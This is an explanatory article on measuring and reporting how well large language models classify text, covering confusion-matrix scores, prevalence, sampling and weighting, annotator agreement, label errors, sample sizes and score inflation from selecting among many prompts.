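# Reporting how well a language model classifies text: held-out tests, confidence intervals and bootstrapped standard errors

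## What a classification score measures

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, relevant or irrelevant to a medical review, or one of a dozen news topics. Until recently, automating this required training a model on texts that people had already sorted. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do it from a written instruction alone. It also makes mistakes, and anyone who wants to use its answers has to find out how many and of what kind. The usual evidence is a score that summarises how well the model's labels agree with the labels people gave the same sample of texts by hand.

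### From a prompt to a category

Given a passage, an LLM computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain how a prompt makes this prediction a classification. If the prompt asks the LLM to classify a student's goal as specific or vague, the most probable continuation is one of those two words, and that word is the label. An *LLM classifier* is an LLM together with a prompt that tells it to assign each text to one of a fixed set of categories.

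A language model's most probable continuation may not be the right label. When Fang and colleagues had a model rate the specificity of students' goals from 0 to 2, it rated seven of the first ten conversations one point higher than the experts did and agreed with them on the other three. In its written reasoning for one of the seven, the model described the goal approvingly as measurable and actionable, which are different qualities from specificity. Finding this pattern of high ratings required the experts' ratings for comparison. Labels used for comparison in this way, which usually come from people, are called *reference labels*.

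palewi.re's *Evaluation*, a chapter of an online class on building a first LLM classifier, gives a complete example. The prompt tells the model to classify payee names as Bar, Hotel, Restaurant or Other. A person enters the correct category for 250 randomly drawn payees, and the model classifies 168 of them, getting 93% right. A conventional classifier trained on the other 82 labels almost everything Other and gets 67% right, though 82 short names is very little training data.

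Unlike a conventional classifier, an LLM classifier can work without a training set. Its prompt may contain only instructions or may add a few labelled examples, which McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) call *zero-shot* and *few-shot* in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, a paper on classifying political texts. The LLM classifier is not necessarily more accurate. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 24 published papers and replaced each paper's predictor with Jev, a commercial model that receives a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. With a zero-shot prompt, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had been trained on the task's own labels.

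A trained classifier has to be tested on labelled texts it hasn't seen, because it can memorise the texts it learned from. An LLM classifier that is prompted rather than trained also needs separate development and test sets. Rewriting a prompt doesn't change the model, but picking the best of several prompts on the scored texts still inflates the score. People tend to skip this split because there is no training step. The palewi.re class states, "With an LLM we skip ahead to the testing phase," and then compares three models on the same 168 payees. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that developers of tools that use an LLM to grade other systems' output rarely separate the data for adjusting the grader from the data for validating it.

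### Four counts and four scores

Suppose an LLM classifier sorts 200 test texts into two categories. According to the reference labels, 40 of the texts are in the "positive" category, the one someone is looking for. Each text falls into one of four cells of a table called the *confusion matrix*, which shows the number of texts in each cell.

| | Classifier answers "positive" | Classifier answers "negative" | Total |
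|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label positive | 34 true positives (TP) | 6 false negatives (FN) | 40 |
| Reference label negative | 8 false positives (FP) | 152 true negatives (TN) | 160 |
| Total | 42 | 158 | 200 |

*Accuracy* is the share of texts that the classifier gets right. *Recall* is the share of the truly positive texts that it finds. *Precision* is the share of its positive answers that are correct. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. For example, a classifier with precision 1.0 and recall 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of 0.18. The next table gives these scores on the 200 texts for the classifier and for one that always answers "negative".

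| Score | Formula | LLM classifier | Always "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all texts | 186/200 = 0.93 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 34/42 = 0.81 | 0/0, undefined |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 34/40 = 0.85 | 0/40 = 0 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 68/82 = 0.83 | 0/40 = 0 |

A classifier that labels every text negative has an accuracy of 0.80 when 80% of the texts are negative, and its accuracy rises as positives become rarer. This happens in real evaluations. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) re-examined a benchmark in which LLMs screened article abstracts for a systematic review, a survey that is supposed to find every relevant study on a question. One model, gemma:7b, reached 96.17% accuracy on 4,496 abstracts while finding none of the 172 relevant ones. Another, llama3.1:8b, found 82 of the 172 but had a lower accuracy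 of 91.80%, so anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have picked the model that found no relevant abstracts.

F1 avoids that problem because its formula leaves out true negatives. If 10,000 easy negative texts were added to the example and all classified correctly, accuracy would rise to 0.999 while F1 stayed at 0.83. But very different mixtures of errors can produce the same F1. In the screening benchmark, llama3.1:8b and a larger model, llama3-Athene:70b, both had an F1 of 0.31. The larger model found only 47 relevant abstracts and raised 82 false alarms, while the smaller one found 82 relevant abstracts but raised 281 false alarms. The two models are not equally useful for a systematic review, because a missed study may never be found, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of reading.

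The same thing happens on a smaller scale when researchers refine category definitions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a classifier that overused its fallback category, Descriptive, which had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.59. Rewriting the definition lowered recall and raised precision, as intended, but the category's F1 only moved from 0.683 to 0.684, so F1 alone would not have shown the rewrite's effect.

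F1 also depends on which category counts as positive. If the 160 texts in the example were the positives, the same answers would give an F1 of 304/318, or 0.96. An F1 of 0.96 or 0.83 is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the positive category. Reporting the four counts removes the ambiguity and lets a reader compute any of these scores.

Calculating any of the four scores conventionally means treating the reference labels as correct. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, notes that researchers may reasonably drop this convention where experts disagree among themselves or make errors. Anglin's substitute in such cases is "percent positive agreement", which is twice the number of texts that both the person and the model label positive, divided by that doubled number plus the number of disagreements. This is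 the same formula as F1, so the 0.83 can also be read as a measure of how well the person and the model agree on positives, without assuming that either was right.

### Three or more categories

With more than two categories, each category has its own precision, recall and F1, calculated by treating all other categories as negative. There are two common ways to average these scores. *Macro-averaging* takes the mean of the per-category scores, so every category has equal weight however few texts it has. *Micro-averaging* pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all categories and computes the score once from the totals, which gives every text equal weight.

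The payee classifier shows how far apart they can lie:

| Category | Texts | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 112 | 104/112 = 0.93 | 104/105 = 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Restaurant | 36 | 32/36 = 0.89 | 32/35 = 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Hotel | 18 | 18/18 = 1.00 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Bar | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.40 |

Macro F1 is 0.80, and micro F1 is 0.93, the same as accuracy. Micro F1 equals accuracy whenever every text has exactly one category, because each error counts once as a false positive (for the category the model chose) and once as a false negative (for the correct category). Pooled precision, recall and F1 therefore all equal the share of right answers.

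Neither average is the correct one in general. Large categories dominate the micro-average, as Anglin points out, and here two thirds of the texts are Other. Small categories can strongly affect the macro-average. Its low value here comes almost entirely from the Bar row, and the sample contained only two bars. If the model had classified one of them as Other, macro F1 would have dropped from 0.80 to 0.76, while accuracy would have changed by 0.006.

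### A score is an estimate

Researchers label a sample of 200 texts to estimate the classifier's recall, precision or F1 over the thousands of others it will sort. That larger collection is the *population*, and the classifier's score on it is unknown. Anglin describes this score as the one we would get from an infinite supply of texts that both a person and the machine had classified. The 0.85 from the sample is an estimate of it, and a different 200 texts would have given a different estimate.

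If people have already labelled every text in the population, however, the score has no sampling error. Madeyski and colleagues make this point about benchmarks that reuse the complete set of abstracts from a finished review. The score is exact for that review, but it is only an estimate of how well the model would do on the next one.

Suppose a thousand teams each drew a random sample of 200 texts from the same population and ran the same *configuration*, meaning the same model version, prompt, examples, sampling settings and rule for turning output into a label. One team might find a recall of 0.85, another 0.80 and another 0.91. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of those scores, which is roughly how far a typical team's score lies from the average. A real team has only one sample and must estimate the standard error from it, either with a formula or with the bootstrap, which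 resamples the team's own texts.

A *confidence interval* is a range around the score, calculated by a method designed so that the range contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. If all thousand teams calculated 95% intervals, about 950 of those intervals should contain the population's recall. The 95% describes the method over many samples. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not, and the team that calculated it cannot tell which.

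*Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which a method's confidence intervals contain the true value. It can be lower than the stated confidence level. In Anglin's simulations, some of the most widely used methods have coverage far below that level when there are few texts and the scores are high, which is common with LLM classifiers.

A score can be based on few texts even when the test set is large, because some scores use only part of the set. In the example, accuracy uses all 200 texts, but recall uses only the 40 whose reference label is positive, and precision only the 42 that the classifier called positive. F1 uses 48, which is every text except the true negatives. One more missed text would lower accuracy by half a percentage point and recall by two and a half. Labelling another 500 negative texts would not improve the estimate of recall. In the payee table, the perfect recall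 for bars is based on two names and the precision of 0.25 on eight, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how the prompt would handle the next hundred bars.

### How often researchers report the uncertainty

Most papers that present language-model benchmarks do not report how uncertain their results are. The most widely cited figure is 16%. Arawjo writes that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers "report any statistics", which is somewhat broader than the finding in the source, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, each presenting a new or substantially changed test of language models. They found that 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". The study covers tests of reasoning and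 coding as well as classification, so it is only indirect evidence about LLM classifiers.

For their review, Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as a classifier to screen 2,189 candidate articles down to 522. They validated this step on 50 labelled articles, with an F1 of 84%. On a sample of that size, one changed answer moves F1 by at least about one percentage point.

Studies that classify text with LLMs also often omit standard errors and confidence intervals. Anglin searched PsycINFO, a database of psychology literature, for peer-reviewed articles that used LLMs and reported precision and recall or F1. Fewer than half gave any standard error or confidence interval. Anglin calls the search informal and gives no exact count, so it can't support a more precise claim. Madeyski and colleagues found that, of 29 papers on screening literature with LLMs, 17 reported accuracy, 7 gave the full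 confusion matrix, and 7 gave confidence intervals, standard errors or standard deviations for their scores.

Rapid adoption is probably part of the explanation. McLaren and colleagues argue that political scientists took up LLMs for labelling text faster than they developed the evaluation practices that should accompany them. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviewed 93 papers in computational social science and found that a large fraction recommended LLM labelling without rigorous validation. Guidance can also lag behind. According to *Enhancing the ECSER pipeline*, a Utrecht thesis, a step-by-step procedure for evaluating classifiers in software-engineering research gave no specific recommendations for LLM classifiers.

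The 24 papers that Šuppa and Kopčan revisited published their scores without confidence intervals. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 test sets, but that count compares only the scores, so readers can't tell from it which differences exceed sampling noise. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this by resampling Jev's test items and found that Jev was significantly ahead on 8 test sets.

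## Drawing, labelling and sizing the sample of texts

The standard error of a score does not account for mistakes in the reference labels, or for differences between the sampled texts and the texts that the classifier will sort. Either can distort the score by far more than the standard error, and labelling more texts in the same way does not reduce the distortion.

### Random samples and convenience samples

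To draw a random sample, a researcher lists every text that the classifier will sort and picks from the list with a random-number generator. The sample then has roughly the same share of positives, and the same mix of easy and hard texts, as the whole collection. A *convenience sample* consists of texts that were easy to get, such as the first 200 rows of a file, the results of a keyword search or a dataset that someone labelled for another purpose. The classifier's scores on a convenience sample can be far from its scores on the whole collection.

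Hate speech detectors can score much higher on the usual test datasets than on a random sample of texts. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew twelve random samples of 20,000 tweets, one for each of eight languages and four countries, from everything posted on a single day. They ran existing detectors, including two prompted LLMs, on these tweets and on the usual datasets. They measured *average precision*, which is the precision averaged over all possible cut-offs when texts are ranked by the detector's score. It was 40% on the usual datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. For one of the LLMs, Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 38.8% to 4.6% on English tweets. These are small models from 2024, so their scores are little guide to how current models perform, but anyone who relied on the usual datasets would have overestimated how well these detectors worked on random tweets.

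Part of the gap comes from the share of hateful texts in each dataset. A detector that ranked texts at random would have an average precision about equal to that share. Only 0.7% of the random tweets were hateful, while the usual datasets contain far more hate speech because their makers searched for it. The rest of the gap comes from the kinds of text involved. In each random sample, Tonneau and colleagues looked at the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest, and on average 32.3% were offensive but not hateful. The usual datasets also emphasised different target groups from the ones people were attacking that day.

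A random sample represents only the collection it came from. The *HateDay* sample represents tweets posted on 21 September 2022, excluding retweets. A researcher who wants to classify next year's posts needs a sample of those posts.

### How prevalence changes precision and F1

*Prevalence* is the share of positive texts in a collection. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision and F1 as functions of recall, the *false-positive rate* (the share of negative texts that the classifier wrongly labels positive), and the ratio of negative to positive texts.

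precision = recall / (recall + false-positive rate × negatives/positives)

F1 = 2 × recall / (recall + false-positive rate × negatives/positives + 1)

In the example of 200 texts, recall is 0.85 and the false-positive rate is 8/160, or 0.05. Suppose the classifier keeps these two rates when it sorts 10,000 texts from a collection where 20% are positive and 10,000 from one where 2% are.

| | 20% positive | 2% positive |
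|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1,700 | 170 |
| False negatives | 300 | 30 |
| False positives | 400 | 490 |
| True negatives | 7,600 | 9,310 |
| Recall | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The classifier recognises each kind of text as well in the second collection as in the first, but the second has 49 negatives for every positive instead of 4, so false alarms outnumber correct finds by almost three to one. Accuracy goes up slightly because the classifier is better at recognising negatives than positives, and the second collection has a larger share of negatives.

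Williams tested the formula on simulated data in which only the number of positives changed, and found that it predicted the new precision well. Real collections also differ in how hard their negatives are to classify, so the false-positive rate may change too, and researchers should check the formula's forecast against a random sample from the new collection.

### Oversampling a rare category

Random sampling becomes expensive when positives are rare. For *NaijaHate*, a study of Nigerian Twitter, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 30,000 random tweets. Only about 48 (0.16%) were hateful. Researchers therefore often *oversample* likely positives, meaning they label a larger share of them than of other texts.

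In the ideal case, a researcher would have separate random samples of the positives and the negatives. The researcher could have drawn the example's 200 texts from the 2% collection this way, taking 40 positives and 160 negatives. Recall would still be a fair estimate, because its formula uses only positives. But precision, F1 and accuracy use both groups, so they would reflect the 20% prevalence that the researcher created. The researcher would report a precision of 0.81 when the true figure was 0.26.

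Researchers can't sample positives directly before labelling the texts, so they use a filter to identify likely ones. Suppose a keyword list splits the 10,000 texts of the 2% collection into 1,000 likely positives and 9,000 unlikely ones. The researcher labels a random half of the likely texts and a random twentieth of the unlikely ones. Each labelled text is weighted by one divided by its probability of selection, so a likely text counts as 2 texts and an unlikely one as 20.

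| | Likely (500 labelled) | Unlikely (450 labelled) | Plain total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 75 | 1 | 76 | 170 |
| False negatives | 5 | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| False positives | 45 | 20 | 65 | 490 |
| True negatives | 375 | 428 | 803 | 9,310 |

The plain totals give a precision of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.68. The weighted totals give 0.26 and 0.40, which match the values for the full collection. Here the plain recall is also wrong, at 0.93 instead of 0.85, because the classifier recognises texts with obvious keywords more easily. Plain recall from an oversampled set is accurate only if the sampled positives resemble the positives in general.

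Keyword filters often give some texts no chance of selection. In the Nigerian study, 93.8% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the search terms used to build the keyword sample. Among the hateful tweets in the keyword sample, only 7.5% contained none. A test set made only of keyword matches would almost completely omit the most common kind of hateful tweet. Weighting couldn't correct the omission, because it requires every text to have a known probability of selection above zero.

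When that condition holds, weighted estimates of accuracy, precision, recall and F1 approach the population's values as the number of labels grows. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) proves this for a general class of scores. The estimates can still be very uncertain. In the table, the unlikely group contributes two positives with a weight of 20 each. Weighted recall would have been 0.95 if the classifier had found both and 0.75 if it had missed both. A researcher who sees this much uncertainty should label more of the unlikely texts.

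According to *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), a formula exists for the sampling probabilities that estimate F1 most precisely, but it requires knowing the F1 in advance. Marchant and Rubinstein address this by labelling in batches and updating the probabilities after each one. In their experiments, this did as well as or better than four other sampling methods in six of seven test cases. For most projects, two or three groups with fixed sampling rates are much easier to carry out and report.

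Some guidance recommends enriched samples without mentioning weights. *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) advises testing on a set with equal numbers of texts in each category and many difficult cases. This is reasonable for the paper's main purpose of checking whether LLMs answer consistently, but accuracy on such a set describes a mix of texts that may not occur in any real collection.

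### Who labels, and how well they agree

If only one person labels the test set, nobody can tell how many of the labels another careful person would dispute. At least two people should label some of the texts without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's. With three people per text, the majority can decide the label. If each of three annotators mislabelled 10% of texts, and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote between two categories would be wrong on 2.8% of texts.

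Annotators' mistakes are usually not independent. In the case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), much of the disagreement came from stable tendencies of individual annotators. A common one is to use a higher or lower threshold than other annotators for calling a text positive. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while two experienced annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If the new annotator alone had labelled a test set, a classifier that matched the experienced annotators would have appeared to miss more than half of the positives.

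Dividing the labelling among several annotators limits the influence of any one person's threshold for applying a label. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, had six annotators, one of whom applied the positive label noticeably more often than the rest. The researchers rotated them through all 20 possible groups of three for the 950 test items. They assigned only one annotator to each of the other 3,800 items, which is a sensible way to divide a limited budget.

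The simplest measure of agreement is the share of texts on which annotators give the same label. It has the same weakness as accuracy when positives are rare. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the *HateDay* tweets, but annotators who called every tweet neutral without reading it would have agreed on 100%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance agreement between two annotators:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

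Pₒ is the share of texts on which the annotators agree. Pₑ is the share expected by chance, if each annotator gave the same number of positive labels but to texts picked at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Suppose the confusion matrix of the 200 texts compared two people instead of a person and an LLM. They agree on 186 texts, so Pₒ is 0.93. One person labelled 20% of the texts positive and the other 21%, so Pₑ is 0.20 × 0.21 + 0.80 × 0.79, or 0.674. Kappa is (0.93 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674), or 0.79. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

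Kappa also depends on prevalence. With the counts for the 2% collection, the two people would agree on 94.8% of texts, slightly more than before, but kappa would be only 0.38. A fixed minimum such as 0.7 is therefore much harder to reach for a rare category. Megahed and colleagues list several alternatives. *Gwet's AC1* limits the expected chance agreement to 50% and works better for rare categories, though it may overstate agreement in balanced data. *Fleiss' kappa* works for three or more annotators, and *Krippendorff's alpha* for any number, even if some labels are missing. Megahed and colleagues recommend calculating several measures. Publishing the annotators' two-by-two table is at least as useful, since readers can then calculate whichever measure they prefer.

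Annotators who disagree about a text can discuss it and settle on a label. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), two experts judged whether a generated text was consistent with its source in 222 disputed examples. They agreed on 75.7% before discussion (κ = 0.49) and on 93.2% after it (κ = 0.85). Only the figures from before discussion measure independent agreement, so an evaluation that reports only the later ones makes the task look clearer than it was. Leaving out the disputed texts would be worse, because it removes the hard cases from the test.

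### How wrong labels change the score

Nahum and colleagues sampled 160 examples from each of four published test sets and found wrong labels in 6.2% to 21.2% of them. Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.83 and lowered that of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller trained model, from 0.76 to 0.73, which reversed their ranking. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had already examined ten standard test sets and reported that slightly more label errors would have been enough to put the worse model ahead.

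Wrong labels can change a classifier's scores. Suppose the counts for the 200 texts are true, but the annotators mislabel 4 of the 40 positives as negative and 8 of the 160 negatives as positive, and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. The reference labels now contain 44 positives, of which 36 are real. The classifier finds 85% of the 36, which is 30.6, and wrongly calls 5% of the other 8 positive, which is 0.4. It therefore appears to find 31 of 44, or about 70%.

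| Score | With true labels | With 12 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 34/40 = 0.85 | 31/44 = 0.70 |
| Precision | 34/42 = 0.81 | 31/42 = 0.74 |
| F1 | 68/82 = 0.83 | 62/86 = 0.72 |
| Accuracy | 186/200 = 0.93 | 176/200 = 0.88 |

Medical researchers face this problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect older one. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive general formulas for the bias. They show that when the new test's mistakes are unrelated to the reference's, all the bias in recall comes from negatives that the reference wrongly marks as positive. The 4 overlooked positives in the example don't bias recall, since the classifier finds the same share of the remaining 36. Rare categories are especially vulnerable. With the same annotator error rates and a prevalence of 2%, most of the reference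 positives would be mistakes, and the classifier's recall would appear to be 0.26 instead of 0.85.

If the annotators and the classifier make the same mistakes, the bias can go the other way. Suppose the 8 mislabelled negatives are exactly the 8 texts that the classifier wrongly called positive, perhaps because the annotators and the classifier both misread sarcasm. If all other labels are correct, precision appears to be 42/42.

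Rechecking only the texts on which the classifier and the annotators disagree tends to overstate performance, because it leaves every mistake they share uncorrected. Medical statisticians call this shortcut *discrepant analysis*. Subtil and colleagues find that it can still be the least bad option in some situations, but most of the literature they review advises against it, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* describes its problems in an appendix. Nahum and colleagues' experts rechecked only labels that conflicted with the LLMs' answers, so the true gain for GPT-4 may be smaller than ten points. Rechecking a random sample of the agreed texts as well would show roughly how many shared mistakes remain.

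### When the human labels are not the truth

For some categories, such as whether a message is condescending, careful people still disagree after discussion. Percent positive agreement suits these cases because it treats neither set of labels as correct. Anglin pairs it with percent negative agreement, the same measure calculated for the negative label. For the 200 texts, positive agreement is 0.83 and negative agreement is 0.96.

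The main benefit of percent positive agreement is that it lets a researcher compare an LLM fairly with people. The researcher can calculate it between two annotators and then between each annotator and the LLM, on the same texts. If the annotators reach 0.84 with each other and the LLM reaches 0.83 with each of them, the LLM agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. If the annotators instead reach 0.95 with each other, the LLM is clearly worse. Neither result shows that the labels are right, because people and LLMs can share a misunderstanding.

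### How many texts to label

The required sample size depends on the score being estimated, its likely value and the precision wanted. For recall, only the positive texts count towards the sample size. Anglin's simulations give the number of positives needed for a 95% confidence interval that extends no more than a chosen distance to either side. In each range below, the lower figure is for a modified bootstrap and the higher is for the Agresti–Coull interval, a formula for proportions. The last two columns show the number of positives needed for ±0.05 divided by the prevalence.

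| True recall | Positives for ±0.10 | Positives for ±0.05 | Positives for ±0.025 | All texts for ±0.05, 25% positive | All texts for ±0.05, 5% positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60–61 | 243–245 | 978–983 | 972–980 | 4,860–4,900 |
| 0.90 | 36–40 | 138–145 | 547–562 | 552–580 | 2,760–2,900 |
| 0.95 | 23–31 | 78–93 | 297–314 | 312–372 | 1,560–1,860 |

At a true recall of 0.90, an interval of ±0.05 requires 138 to 145 positive texts. To find that many, a researcher would have to label 552 to 580 random texts if a quarter of the collection is positive, or 2,760 to 2,900 if 5% is. Halving the width of the interval requires about four times as many texts. The running example has 40 positives, which is too few even for an interval of ±0.10, since that requires 48 to 51 at a recall of 0.85.

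The totals give the required number of positives only on average. A random draw of 2,760 texts at 5% prevalence contains fewer than 138 positives almost half the time, and about 3,100 texts are needed for a better than 90% chance of reaching that number. The true recall is also unknown beforehand, so it is safer to plan for a value at the low end of what seems plausible. These figures assume independent texts, and texts that share an author carry less information. Comparing two classifiers needs a separate calculation.

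Precision takes fewer labels to estimate than recall when a category is rare. Estimating precision requires labels only for texts that the classifier marks as positive, which can be identified before any labelling. A researcher who expects a precision of 0.90 can draw 145 of them at random and have people label only those. Estimating recall also requires finding the positives that the classifier missed, which could be anywhere among the texts it marked as negative. At the 0.16% prevalence of the Nigerian tweets, finding 138 positives by random sampling would mean labelling about 86,000 texts.

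## How trying many prompts inflates the score

A classifier's score on a sample of labelled texts depends partly on luck, because the sample may happen to contain texts that suit the prompt. When a researcher scores many prompts on the same sample and keeps the highest-scoring one, that prompt is likely to have been lucky as well as good, so its score falls on new texts. Fang and colleagues call this the *winner's curse*, a term from statistics, and point out that it arises whenever people compare alternatives on the same data, including questionnaires.

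The *development set* is the labelled texts a researcher uses to write, compare and choose configurations. The *test set* is the labelled texts the researcher keeps aside until the configuration is final. The winner's curse inflates the score on the development set but not on the test set, because the test texts played no part in the choice.

### The best of twenty equal prompts

Suppose a researcher writes twenty prompts that all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and scores each on 100 texts. The standard error of each score is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100), or 0.04. The largest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt would therefore score, on average, about 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.04, or 0.875, on the texts used to choose it and 0.80 on new texts.

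The errors are not really independent, because the researcher scores all the prompts on the same texts. An easy sample raises every score, and this shared luck has no effect on which prompt comes first. Only the luck that is specific to each prompt contributes to the inflation:

expected inflation = mₖ × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the prompts' scores, and mₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of twenty prompts would score about 0.85 on average. The next table gives the average score of the best prompt when every prompt has a true accuracy of 0.80.

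| Prompts tried | 100 texts, independent | 100 texts, correlation 0.5 | 400 texts, independent | 400 texts, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.847 | 0.833 | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.837 | 0.826 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.871 | 0.850 | 0.835 |

Five prompts already produce more than half the inflation of twenty, so a researcher who tries "only a few" is not safe.

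The correlation ρ between two prompts' results can be estimated from d, the share of texts that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If both prompts have accuracy p, then ρ = 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)). At an accuracy of 0.80, independent prompts would differ on 32 of 100 texts, and prompts with a correlation of 0.5 would differ on 16. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models and counted the test texts on which the old and new prompts differed. When the task was to decide whether a courtroom statement is hearsay, they differed on 17 of 49 texts for one model and 13 of 49 for the other. On multiple-choice questions, one model's prompts differed on 25 of 393. These counts correspond to correlations of about 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8.

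Trying many prompts inflates F1 for a rare category more than it inflates accuracy, because fewer texts contribute to F1. In the running example of 200 texts, the standard error is about 0.018 for accuracy and 0.045 for F1. With twenty equally good prompts whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, the highest accuracy would average 0.95 instead of 0.93, and the highest F1 would average 0.89 instead of 0.83.

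### When some prompts really are better

Real prompts differ in quality, so part of the best prompt's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding to calculate how much:

genuine share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

The lead is the best prompt's score minus the average score of all the prompts. In the formula, s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies, and e is the standard deviation of the chance error specific to each prompt.

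Suppose the twenty prompts have true accuracies that average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.02. On 100 texts, with a correlation of 0.5, e is about 0.028. The best prompt would score 0.865 on average, but only a third of its lead over the average prompt would be real, so its true accuracy would average 0.82. On 400 texts, the best prompt would score 0.846 on average and have an average true accuracy of 0.83. The larger development set inflates the score less and leads to a slightly better choice of prompt.

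Hu and Tang checked the formula in nine settings by choosing prompts on one set of texts and scoring them on another. The predicted and observed shares differed by 0.064 on average. Because Hu and Tang took the formula's inputs from the same data, this shows that the formula has the right form but doesn't show that a researcher could forecast the share in advance. With 16 development texts, the genuine share was between 1% and 51%.

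### A bound for every prompt tried

The calculations above give averages. A researcher who wants a guarantee can start from *Hoeffding's inequality*. For a single prompt, fixed in advance and scored on n random texts, the probability that its score misses its true accuracy by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²). The *union bound* extends this to k prompts. The probability that at least one of them misses by more than t is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most 2k·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a chosen risk δ and solving for t gives:

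error ≤ √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all k prompts at once, including whichever one the researcher picks. With 100 texts and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.136 for one prompt and 0.183 for twenty. If the best of twenty scores 0.875, the researcher can conclude that its true accuracy is at least 0.69. The bound grows slowly with the number of prompts because that number is inside a logarithm, and even 1,000 prompts would raise it only to 0.230. Reducing the bound to 0.05 for twenty prompts would take 1,337 texts.

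The bound is pessimistic. For a single prompt with an accuracy of 0.80, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.04, or 0.078. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much larger margin because it has to hold for every possible accuracy, including 0.50, where scores vary most. The union bound then adds the twenty prompts' probabilities of a misleading score. This sum overstates the chance that at least one score is misleading, because an unusually easy sample inflates many prompts' scores at once.

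The bound also doesn't directly cover prompts that a researcher writes after reading the errors. A different sample would have shown different errors and led to different prompts, so k has to include every prompt the researcher might have written. Ten rounds of editing with five possible edits in each would give 5¹⁰ possible final prompts, or nearly 10 million, and the bound on 100 texts would be 0.31. If the researcher can write anything, there is no such value of k to put in the formula. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) pursues tighter bounds that use prior information about which prompts are plausible, but for most projects a test set is simpler.

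### Ways to overfit without training

*Overfitting* means adapting a configuration to quirks of the development set that new texts don't share. Picking the highest-scoring prompt from a list is only one way to overfit.

Many researchers read a prompt's errors and edit the instructions by hand. Fang and colleagues did this with ten conversations in their example about students' goals, and raised the model's agreement with the experts from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.222 to 0.894. Some of this gain is probably real, since the first prompt defined specificity poorly. But they edited the prompt in response to its errors on these ten conversations, so agreement on them can't show how well the prompt would do on others. Fang and colleagues recommend editing prompts this way only on development texts.

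An edit is more likely to help on new texts if it states a general rule. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, found that their models often classified bills about abortion under health, while the codebook puts them under civil rights. The note they added to the prompt applies to every future bill on abortion, whereas a note about one oddly worded bill would probably fix only that bill. According to *TextReg* (2026), overfitted prompts often grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions that fit only the sample, so a prompt that gets longer with every round of editing may be overfitted.

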